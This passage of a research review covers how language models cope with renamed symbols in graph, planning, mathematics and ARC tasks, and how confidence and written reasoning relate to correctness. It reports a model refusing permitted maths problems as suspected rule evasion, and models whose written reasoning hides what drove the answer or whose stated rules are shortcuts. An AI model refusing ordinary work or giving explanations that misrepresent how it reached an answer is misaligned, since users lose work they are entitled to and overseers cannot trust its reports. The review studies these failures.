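| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The researchers then fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems. It reached about 90% accuracy in roughly 500 steps when the symbols were letters or English adjectives, but needed about 5,000 steps when they were the unused tokens.

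Collapse may explain the delay, but earlier training also gave letters and adjectives an advantage, and letters often serve as variable names. Giving the unused tokens new, well-separated vectors before fine-tuning would show how much of the delay came from collapse. The effect might be smaller in the larger models, whose unused tokens are less alike.

### Why this doesn't explain the isomorphism errors

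The relabelled graphs in the test by Thushalika and colleagues had at most 20 nodes, and numbers such as 0 to 19 are among the most common tokens in training text. Their vectors are well trained, so the inequality for never-correct tokens doesn't apply to them. The models also didn't have to copy a node name to the output, because the instructed prompt required only a label as the reply. Neither collapse nor the difficulty of copying unseen symbols can by itself explain those errors.

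Longer names might cause other problems. Lazić and colleagues also trained models on symbols made of several familiar letters, which leaves no unseen tokens to collapse. The models handled new symbols of the lengths they had trained on but did worse on symbols one token longer. Some models cut the symbols short, and others confused symbols with the same beginning. Similar mistakes could have contributed to GPT-5-nano's lower accuracy with node names such as 8392, but nobody appears to have checked.

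Even a perfectly lexinvariant model could fail on graph isomorphism. Lexinvariance concerns renaming symbols throughout the entire text, which would change the names in both edge lists in the same way, but an isomorphism test relabels only one of the two graphs. For example, a model might use a rule that requires most edges in the two lists to match. Renaming both lists together doesn't affect this rule, yet it rejects most relabelled copies of sparse graphs.

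A transformer's ability to match identical tokens may make relabelled graphs harder to compare. The number 0 has the same embedding in both lists, so attention can easily connect the two nodes labelled 0, whether or not they correspond. No published experiment seems to have tested whether this causes the errors.

### Evidence that models form abstract variables

Large language models can represent a symbol by its role in a pattern. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B on sequences of arbitrary English tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. After two examples, such as "lamp river lamp" and "cloud fork cloud", the model had to complete a third, such as "stone apple". It was right 95% of the time.

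The researchers found three groups of attention heads that together solve the task. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers represent the third token as an A or a B, depending on which earlier token it repeats. Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers predict whether an A or a B comes next, and retrieval heads in later layers find the token that letter stands for.

To test this account, Yang and colleagues paired prompts so that the same token was an A in one and a B in the other. Copying the activity of the relevant heads from one prompt to the other shifted the model's preference towards the answer under the other rule. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Switching off less important heads in the same layers did so only when almost all the heads were off.

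The first two groups still kept some information about the particular tokens, so the variables were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on a problem's content.

Llama 3.3 70B, which rejected most relabelled graphs, belongs to the same model family, so its errors are unlikely to come from a complete inability to form abstract variables. But the pattern task involves two variables in a fixed order, whereas comparing two 20-node graphs requires keeping track of 20 nodes in each and finding a matching between them that preserves every edge.

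*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) trained small networks on the same two patterns to find out when such variables develop. The researchers altered a network's internal numbers at the third token, replacing the average difference that marks one rule with the one that marks the other. For example, the correct next token after "p q q, r s" is s, but a network that uses abstract roles should answer r after this change. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer changes in this way.

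More varied training data raised the flip rate, from near zero with 200 different examples to 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it rose from 5% with two rules to 95% with ten. When every token kept the same role throughout training, with some always A and others always B, the networks solved new problems with the same roles almost perfectly, yet the flip rate was close to zero. When the researchers reversed the roles, networks with the small vocabulary failed, while those with larger vocabularies still succeeded. A network can therefore be highly accurate on familiar data while using a method that fails when symbols change roles.

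Even a feed-forward network without attention reached a flip rate of 100%. Li and Webb tested new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary, while the theorem by Boix-Adserà and colleagues concerns symbols that never occurred in training, so the two results are compatible. The small transformers developed only the first of the three groups of heads found in Llama.

### Recognizing a symbol without being able to use it

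A model can represent an entity consistently and still fail to reason with it. Suppose a model has learned that Mira works for Acme and that Acme is based in Oslo. To say where Mira's employer is based, it has to combine the two facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts of this kind. They also trained it on two-step questions, but left 5% of the facts out of these questions, so those facts appeared in training only on their own.

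With enough training, the model correctly answered new two-step questions when the second fact came from the 95% of facts, but it stayed near chance when the second fact came from the other 5%, even though it had learned that fact.

The model's successes depended on representing each entity consistently across contexts. The researchers replaced the internal vector for an entity, such as Acme, with the vector for the same entity from another context. Early in training this usually made the answer wrong, but later it didn't, and accuracy on new two-step questions rose at the same time.

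The failures arose in the upper layers. When a question asks for a single fact, such as Acme's location, the lower layers retrieve "Oslo" and the upper layers only turn it into output. In a two-step question, the lower layers retrieve "Acme", and the upper layers then have to retrieve its location. The upper layers had learned to do this only for facts that had appeared as the second step in training.

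Running the same four layers twice largely solved the problem, because the second pass can reuse what the layers learned from single facts. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact came from the 5%, and to 84% when both did. A Llama-style model with the same change reached only 83% and 54%. *DiscoLoop* (2026) also reports that a looped transformer was far from perfectly accurate on a similar task, especially on combinations unlike those in training.

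These facts were in the model's weights, while the edges in a graph problem are in the prompt, so the study doesn't directly explain errors on relabelled graphs. It does suggest why writing down intermediate steps can help. Once the model has written "Acme", the name is part of its input, and the model only has to recall Acme's location, which it can already do in one step.

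## Do models that reason step by step still fail?

Models that reason step by step still fail on some renamed tasks, but the best of them lose far less accuracy than models that answer at once. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced the names in 360 planning tasks with random strings. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers, solved 20 tasks with the ordinary names and none with the random ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which does reason at length, solved 245 with the ordinary names and 231 with the random ones, but used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks. Some other reasoning models lost much more accuracy than Gemini did.

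### What written steps make possible

A model that must immediately output whether two graphs are isomorphic has to compare them in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. If it can write intermediate steps first, it can compare the graphs in stages, because each step it writes becomes part of the input for the next.

Take the triangle with a tail, with edges 0-1, 0-2, 0-3 and 1-2, and a relabelled copy with edges 0-2, 0-3, 1-2 and 2-3. A model could compare them like this:

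1. Count neighbours. Nodes 0, 1, 2 and 3 have 3, 2, 2 and 1 neighbours in the original, and 2, 1, 3 and 2 in the copy.
2. Propose a matching. Node 0 must become 2 and node 3 must become 1. Nodes 1 and 2 can become 0 and 3.
3. Test each edge. 0-1 becomes 0-2, 0-2 becomes 2-3, 0-3 becomes 1-2, and 1-2 becomes 0-3. All four are in the copy's list, which has no other edges, so the graphs are isomorphic.

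If an edge fails the test, the model can go back and try another matching.

The model can also make a mistake at each written step, and these mistakes do more harm on isomorphic pairs. A single misread edge can make a correct matching look wrong, but the model would accept a non-isomorphic pair only if it overlooked every edge that doesn't fit. Rechecking each edge that seems not to fit would catch many of these mistakes.

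Thushalika and colleagues did not test a reasoning condition, so the best evidence on whether written steps help with renamed problems comes from planning.

### Blocksworld and its scrambled versions

In a planning task, the solver must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In Blocksworld, a standard example, a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. It can hold only one block at a time and cannot lift a block that has another on top. The hand can "pick up" a block from the table, "put down" a block on the table, "unstack" a block from another block, or "stack" a block on another block.

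Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. Four actions are enough. The right-hand column shows the same plan with random strings in place of all the names.

| Step | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C A | vuk r m |
| 2 | put-down C | ozi r |
| 3 | pick-up A | dra m |
| 4 | stack A B | lem m t |

The solver also receives rules for when each action is possible and what it changes. With the ordinary names, picking up a block requires the block to be clear and on the table, and the hand to be empty. In the scrambled version, `dra x` might require `hof x`, `jix x` and `wem`. A reader can no longer picture blocks and a hand, but the rules still determine exactly which plans work.

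Researchers can also relabel a task with misleading English words. *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests, includes a version called Mystery Blocksworld, in which "pick up" becomes "attack" and a block on top of another "craves" it. As with the swapped operators in code, the words' usual meanings can interfere with the new ones.

GPT-4 failed most of PlanBench's Blocksworld tests even with the ordinary names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 tasks with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random names. Earlier models had solved a few per cent of the tasks with misleading words and none with random names. PlanBench had published the misleading version two years earlier, so o1-preview may have seen it in training, which could explain why it did better there than with random names.

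### Language models against classical planners

Those tasks were small, with at most five blocks and plans of at most 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues used much harder ones. They took eight domains, or types of task, from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per task and could not use tools, and the program VAL checked every plan. The study first appeared in November 2025, and a later version added Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

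For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, which search for a plan by applying the rules directly. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. Names make no difference to these programs, so their scores are the same in both columns.

| System | Ordinary names (of 360) | Random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
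| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners. With random names, it still solved more than DecStar and only three fewer than Scorpion Maidu. How it compared with the planners varied widely by domain. With ordinary names, Gemini solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. But Gemini solved only 16 of the tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

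Comparing the results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The prompt asked for only the plan, so GPT-4.1 couldn't work anything out in writing first, whereas GPT-5 reasons before it answers. But GPT-5 is also a newer model with different training.

Chance could account for some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 tasks. In one domain, delivering packages by truck, it solved four more tasks with random names than with ordinary ones. If the names made no difference and n tasks changed outcome in either direction, the net change would have a standard deviation of √n. A loss of 14 would therefore be statistically significant only if fewer than about 50 tasks changed outcome. GPT-5's loss of 53 would be significant even if all 360 tasks had changed outcome.

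### Recognizing a familiar domain

Gemini shows its reasoning, so Corrêa and colleagues could check whether Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the scrambled domains. In four of the eight, including Blocksworld, it consistently identified the original domain from the rules alone. For example, it identified Sokoban, a game in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid, even though every name was a random string.

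To do this, the model has to match unfamiliar actions to familiar ones by their conditions and effects, which is much like matching the nodes of two relabelled graphs. Once it has the match, it can use strategies it learned in training, so reasoning from the rules only partly explains its success in these domains.

The other four domains show how it does without that help. Adding up the published scores for each group gives:

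| Domains | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 | 97 |
| Not recognized | 141 | 134 |

The net loss was seven tasks in each group. If Gemini had depended on recognizing the domain, it should have lost more tasks in the group where it didn't recognize it. This is good evidence that the model can plan without familiar names, at least in domains of this kind.

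### The cost in reasoning tokens

Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the scrambled tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. It may therefore have failed some tasks because it ran out of tokens rather than because it was unable to find the plan. The scrambled names may account for part of the increase, because a random string usually takes more tokens than a common word and a long plan repeats the strings hundreds of times.

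Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of scrambling 300 four-block Blocksworld puzzles by using misleading words. The table gives the percentage solved and the average number of tokens written. The last two models are reasoning models, and the researchers told the others to think step by step.

| Model | Ordinary names: solved, tokens | Misleading words: solved, tokens |
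|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92, 556 | 18, 3,837 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40, 760 | 2, 1,142 |
| Qwen2.5-32B Instruct | 38, 353 | 0, 1,479 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81, 2,387 | 8, 8,500 |
| QwQ-32B | 96, 3,633 | 35, 16,186 |

All five models wrote more but solved far fewer puzzles when the words were misleading. QwQ wrote more than four times as much and still failed on about two thirds of them. Writing out the reasoning therefore does not guarantee success on renamed tasks, even tiny ones. Llama 3.3 70B, which rejected most relabelled graphs when it had to answer immediately, did almost no better on these puzzles when it wrote out its steps.

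Across 14 more scrambled versions of the same puzzles, QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%, depending on the words used. With 300 puzzles per version, chance alone would shift each score by only about three points. QwQ did worst when the new words formed natural pairs, such as "open" and "close", or belonged to one subject, such as gardening or legal proceedings. It did better with largely unrelated words. This fits the results from code, where QwQ solved most short programs with unfamiliar operators but very few with swapped ones.

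QwQ identified one version, which used random strings, as Blocksworld and needed only about 2,000 tokens, so its training data probably included something similar. Its reasoning on the other versions did not mention Blocksworld.

A larger token allowance can partly offset the difficulty. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a robot planning system that calls a language model repeatedly. On Mystery Blocksworld, the misleading words made Qwen3-32B reason at such length that the system needed a larger allowance per call to beat an earlier system's score of 70%. A smaller allowance was enough with gpt-oss-120b.

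### What changes inside the model as it reasons

Kharlapenko and colleagues also looked at how QwQ represents the renamed actions while it works. They recorded the model's internal vectors for each action at many points in its reasoning. If $r_a$ is the average vector for action a at one point and A is the set of all four actions, they computed

$$\tilde r_a = r_a - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a' \in A} r_{a'}.$$

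Subtracting the average removes what the four actions have in common and leaves what sets each one apart. Across the scrambled versions, the resulting vectors for "pick up" under its various names became more alike as the reasoning went on, until about 7,000 tokens. They were always more similar to one another than to the vectors for different actions. The model seems to build a representation of what each action does that depends less and less on its name.

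To test whether these representations help, the researchers took them from the later stages of solved puzzles and mixed them into the early stages of other puzzles. For an internal vector h and a refined vector v, the mixture was

$$h' = \tfrac{2}{3}h + \tfrac{1}{3}v,$$

which they then scaled back to the length of h. This raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on some versions, though the average gain was smaller. Vectors averaged over all the scrambled versions helped more than vectors from the version being solved. That is a sign that the useful part is the action's role and not its name.

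Adding random vectors in the early layers also raised accuracy. The researchers suggest that the noise weakened the words' original meanings. If so, part of QwQ's difficulty is setting those meanings aside.

QwQ's base model, which has no training in long reasoning, formed similar representations when it was given text QwQ wrote. The ability to adapt to new names may therefore be common among language models. Reasoning training adds the tendency to write enough text for the adaptation to happen. The experiments covered only one reasoning model and one kind of puzzle, and QwQ failed on most of the scrambled puzzles despite the adaptation.

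### Renaming a task a little at a time

A scrambled task can be hard because its names are unfamiliar or because the plan is long and complicated. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) separated the two by replacing a growing share of the action and relation names in the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless ones. The renaming didn't change the shortest plan for each task. They tested Qwen 2.5-72B and used a program to simulate every plan.

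| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model solved 16 tasks, down from 27. It never declined to answer, but more of its plans contained malformed actions or actions that were impossible at that point.

The study also estimated how hard each task is from its structure alone. The calculation assumes that actions never undo anything, so once a block has been on the table, it counts as being there for good. It then adds up the number of rounds of actions needed to reach each unmet part of the goal. This estimate closely tracked the length of the shortest plan (an average rank correlation of 0.93 over three domains). Renaming doesn't change it, so an estimate of this kind cannot predict that a model will do worse on the renamed task.

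This experiment provides little evidence about reasoning models. It tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model that does not reason at length. Its instructions were to think through the states but return only the list of actions. Its output was also limited to 2,048 tokens, far fewer than QwQ used on four-block puzzles with misleading words.

In a side experiment in the same study, which used a different sample of tasks, Qwen 2.5-72B did slightly better with uninformative names. It solved 30% of the tasks with ordinary names and 35% of a separately generated set with uninformative ones. Debnath and colleagues have no explanation for this. The two sets contained different tasks, so the comparison doesn't contradict the main result. But the choice of tasks matters a lot, since the same model solved 67.5% of one sample with ordinary names and 30% of another.

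### The same towers written as a graph

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan for block-stacking tasks, and whether it still does when nothing in the text suggests blocks. In each task, the solver must dig certain goal blocks out of towers and stack them in a given order.

The length of the shortest plan is easy to calculate. Every block above a goal block takes two actions to remove, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Each goal block except the lowest then takes two more actions to place. If T is the set of goal blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks above b, the total is

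$$C = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,\text{depth}(b) + 2(|T| - 1).$$

One task has two goal blocks, with seven blocks above one and three above the other. The shortest plan therefore has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

In the rewritten version, the table becomes the root of a graph, each tower becomes a chain of nodes leading away from the root, and the hand becomes a node that can hold one other node. "Unstack" becomes "detach node", which is possible only for a node at the end of a chain. The results table shows how many valid plans Gemini found in three sets of tasks.

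| What increases from task to task | Tasks | Blocks | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height and number of towers, and number of goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 14 |
| Height of the towers | 48 | 13 | 14 |
| Number of towers and goal blocks | 43 | 14 | 13 |

Gemini solved 43 of the 124 tasks when they were posed as blocks and 41 when they were posed as graphs. Bohnet and colleagues read this as evidence of genuine reasoning about structure. The result counts against the idea that the model relies on the word "block" or on remembered Blocksworld plans.

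But the experiment replaced one meaningful vocabulary with another. "Root", "leaf" and "detach" are ordinary graph terms that describe what the operations do, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the names mean nothing.

A model's totals on two versions of a task can also be nearly equal even when its results differ by plan length. In the first set, Gemini solved all 15 of the tasks with the shortest plans as blocks, but only 8 of them as graphs. Of the 18 tasks with longer plans, it solved one as blocks and six as graphs. Several attempts at each task would show how much of this odd pattern is chance. Of the 19 graph plans that failed in this set, 12 had exactly as many steps as the shortest valid plan, so in those cases the model probably had the right method but made a slip.

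When Gemini's plans succeeded, it had used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, whatever the kind of task. At that rate, a task whose shortest plan has 500 steps takes about 23,500 tokens. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model works through the plan one step at a time. Failures tended to occur at high token counts, which would fit with the model reaching its token limit or accumulating errors.

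The model seems to follow a fixed method. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, so that clearing one tower after another was no longer the best approach, only 10% of the plans were as short as possible. Most of the other valid plans were about 25 to 35% longer than necessary.

The study also reports that Gemini solved tasks on which classical planners failed, but the planners had only 60 seconds, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. A short program that followed the procedure behind the formula would solve every task in the three sets.

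### Altered text in competition mathematics

A model may also fail on an altered problem because it cannot read the new text, even though it could solve the problem underneath. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 reversible changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The numbers, the logic and the answer stayed the same, and whenever a change needed decoding, the prompt explained how. The 13 changes fall into four groups:

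- Word substitutions. One version writes "3(p)" for "p" and defines the new term in the text. Another replaces words with their opposites, so that "most" means "least".
- Interleaving. The text alternates between two problems, by line, by word or by character, and the model has to solve only one of them.
- Reversal. The sentences, the words, or the characters within each word appear in reverse order.
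- Grids. The text runs through a block of characters along an unusual path, for instance down one column and up the next.

Averaged over all 13 changes, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Claude's drop came mostly from refusals. It declined most prompts that involved rearranged characters, perhaps because its safety filters classified them as attempts to get around its rules. Users can see a refusal, so these failures were not silent. Among models with downloadable weights, accuracy fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B.

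Of these changes, the substitutions are the most like relabelling, and all the models handled them relatively well. The large losses came from changes that break words into separate characters, which destroys the familiar tokens. When the text of two problems alternated character by character, Qwen3 solved none of them.

The grid results are the clearest evidence that reading is the obstacle. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran left and right along the rows, but 65% when the same text ran down and up the columns. Qwen3's score fell from 16% to about 1%. The mathematics was identical in both versions, so the drop must come from difficulty recovering the text or from that work leaving less capacity to solve the problem.

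Golikov and colleagues scored only the final answers, so they could not tell these two possibilities apart on any single problem. Asking the models to write out the decoded text and nothing else would show how often they misread it. The token limit also matters, because an answer that reached 32,000 tokens counted as wrong. Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average for one of the grids and solved none of the problems.

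In a further experiment that required no decoding, the researchers gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the models with downloadable weights, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem when others came before it. In the middle and late layers, the models they examined still directed 10 to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while solving the last one. Golikov and colleagues blame this leftover attention, but the measurement doesn't prove that it caused the errors. Answers that ran past the limit of 128,000 tokens also counted as wrong, and several problems use up that limit faster than one. If earlier reasoning does interfere with later reasoning, it would do more harm on scrambled tasks, which take more tokens to solve than ordinary ones.

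### Research mathematics

AI systems also solved major open problems in mathematics in 2026, including some about graphs. Howlett (2026) reported in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July. The conjecture is that any connected graph that stays connected when any one edge is removed has a collection of cycles that uses every edge exactly twice. In November, Aaronson reported Anthropic's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and a new algorithm that finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight connecting all the nodes of a graph, in time proportional to the graph's size. The main ideas for the algorithm came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A theorem about all graphs cannot depend on how the nodes are named, and proof checkers have confirmed some of the year's results line by line. These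 results rule out a general inability of language models to handle abstract structure. They don't show how often a model gets a routine renamed task right, because one correct proof settles a conjecture, however many attempts came before it. Abilities can also be uneven within mathematics. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called the ten results that OpenAI had announced in August extraordinarily impressive, but wrote that models did not yet seem better than all humans at every aspect of the subject. To measure reliability, a test has to count every failure on a fixed set of tasks, as the planning studies did.

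## Why does a wrong answer look the same as a right one?

A wrong answer can look the same as a right one because the model's method can fail without changing anything the user sees. The answer has the same form, the stated confidence may be just as high, and the explanation may read just as well. Average scores can hide these failures, and some training methods reward them. Longer reasoning and disagreement between repeated answers give some warning, but neither is reliable.

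### One word and its probability

Before a model prints a label, it assigns a probability to each option. At a temperature of zero, it prints "non-isomorphic" whether that option's probability is 51% or 99.9%. Some services show these probabilities, and a user can also prompt the model for a confidence score. Either figure is useful only if it falls when the answers get worse.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) compared confidence with accuracy for six models on French inputs, before and after small surface edits. Among the answers Qwen3-14B gave with 40 to 50% confidence, average confidence stayed near 46%, but accuracy was 50.9% on the original inputs and 33.6% on the heavily edited ones.

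Above 80% confidence, the relationship between confidence and accuracy hardly changed. The edits may still have caused errors among those questions. If an edit makes a question harder and the model's confidence falls too, the answer moves to a lower confidence band and calibration stays good. Such errors are not silent, because the lower confidence is a warning.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) used four collections of factual questions to measure how stable a model's stated confidence is when the prompt changes. Rewording the request for an answer gave an average stability score of 0.986, and rewording the request for a confidence figure gave 0.913. Stable confidence is desirable if the answer is still right, but it hides any error that the new wording causes.

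The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can also be stable under one harmless change but not another. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), they stayed within a preset margin after paraphrasing in 93.8% of cases in one comparison and 100% in another. Reordering the evidence changed them more, although the order carried no information. The raw probabilities were a poor guide to uncertainty. Their spread had almost no correlation with the spread of the exact probabilities (−0.001), but the correlation was 0.74 after calibration.

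None of these three studies renamed the symbols of a formal problem, so they are only indirect evidence about confidence under relabelling. *Fragile Reasoning* tested new names and new number formats on 677 school mathematics problems. Between 28.8% and 45.1% of answers changed, depending on the model, and the number formats had a larger effect than the names. But these figures don't measure changes in confidence, and the three models tested were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

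A direct test would record the model's confidence on each problem and on a relabelled copy. If confidence falls when the answer goes from right to wrong and stays the same otherwise, a drop in confidence is a useful warning.

### How confidence can rise without evidence

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof that some simple neural networks become more confident the further an input lies from their training data. These networks divide possible inputs into regions and apply one straight-line formula in each. The outermost regions have no outer edge, so their formulas apply however far out an input lies.

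Suppose such a network chooses between two labels, and t is the distance travelled away from the data in some direction. The difference between the two labels' scores is then at + b for some fixed numbers a and b, and the probability of the first label is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(at+b)}}.$$

If a is 0.5 and b is 0, the probability is 73% at a distance of 2 and 99.995% at a distance of 20. The network was trained on no data at either distance, and its confidence rises only because the straight line continues.

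Training several networks and checking whether they agree doesn't necessarily expose a wrong answer. Rocha and colleagues fitted networks to a rippling mathematical surface and asked about points far from the training data. A model that had found the exact rule could settle 56.3% of these questions from the training data alone. Groups of separately trained networks gave wrong answers to those questions with high confidence.

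This result shows that a network can be highly confident on an input unlike anything in its training data. It doesn't carry over directly to language models. Their tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, and most transformers rescale their internal vectors at every layer, so an input can't move ever further from the training data in the same sense.

### An explanation that did not produce the answer

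Written reasoning is called faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. One common test puts a hint in the prompt, such as a suggestion that a certain option is correct. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. A reader would see an argument for the answer but not the reason the model chose it.

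According to the same review, reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. So the steps are more likely to matter on a problem that a model can't solve in one step, such as matching two large graphs. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though that study used only one type of hint.

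Another approach is to remove or replace parts of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found in 2025 that 30 to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Cutting half of the steps barely lowered performance. But a step with no effect isn't necessarily a false account of the reasoning. For example, rechecking a correct edge wouldn't change the answer, but the same check could catch a mistake in another case.

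Experiments by Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University are harder to explain this way. When the group replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, performance on a formal task did not get worse. A model trained only on correct reasoning sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached a correct solution.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disputes the wider scepticism. He told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, and that an earlier critique from Apple reflected a training quirk absent from GPT-5.5 and later models. The researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that findings on small open models may not hold for the leading ones. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning.

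A language model's correct answer to a math problem sometimes follows reasoning that doesn't lead to it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls the jump to the answer a miracle step. To find out where these answers came from, the researchers made models give only a final answer and collected the most probable candidates, up to 64 per question. The models could often produce the right answer without any reasoning, particularly on problems where they had written a miracle step. Some answers may have been easy to guess, but the researchers think memory of the training data contributed significantly.

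### Right output, wrong rule

Puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) let researchers compare a model's output with the rule behind it. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In text form, a number from 0 to 9 stands for each colour. The numbers are arbitrary names, like the node numbers in a graph.

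Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three reasoning models 480 simpler puzzles of this type and asked for both the grid and the rule. With text input and programming tools, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people who saw the puzzles as pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that relied on an unintended pattern, as did about 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 19% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 7% of people's. The comparison with people is approximate, because about 19% of people's correct grids came with a rule that was missing or too unclear to classify.

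In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the rarest numbers, sort them and take the second smallest, and this gave the correct grid. For example, in a row with colours coded as 2, 5 and 7, the middle colour is 5, which is also the second smallest number. If 9 replaces 5, the row becomes 2, 9, 7. The middle colour is now 9, but Claude's rule gives 7. Renaming the colours would therefore expose the shortcut, which gives the right answer on the original grid.

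The stated rules were part of the models' answers, not their private reasoning. But in over 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues examined, the grid followed from the stated rule, so the rules are reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles.

A model can also state the right rule and still produce the wrong grid. Given the puzzles as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 80% of failures on similar visual puzzles to misreading the images. A wrong output alone therefore doesn't show which step failed.

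Even when a model has the correct rule, it may not use it. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five newer models on the 400 public ARC training puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether examples followed it, make a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to an input. The models solved 63 to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58%.

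Part of this drop arises because a model must pass five tests instead of one. Better evidence comes from cases where a model wrote a program that solved all of the puzzle's own examples but still failed the other tests. In those cases, the model's wrong answers matched its program's output only 21% of the time. A low figure is almost inevitable, because a wrong answer can't match the output of a fully correct program. Still, it means that a wrong rule didn't cause most of these errors.

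### What averages conceal

A model's average score can stay stable while many of its individual answers change. In the same study, GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another. Only 146 puzzles were in both groups, so the outcome changed on 81 puzzles.

Rewording has a similar effect. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing multiple-choice science questions lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the drop understates how many answers depended on the wording.

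Averaging over examples of one task can also make a model seem to understand the task better than it does. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) gave models ten test grids for each puzzle, and the best model solved all ten on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Its average score across grids could still be high, because a single wrong grid is enough to fail a puzzle.

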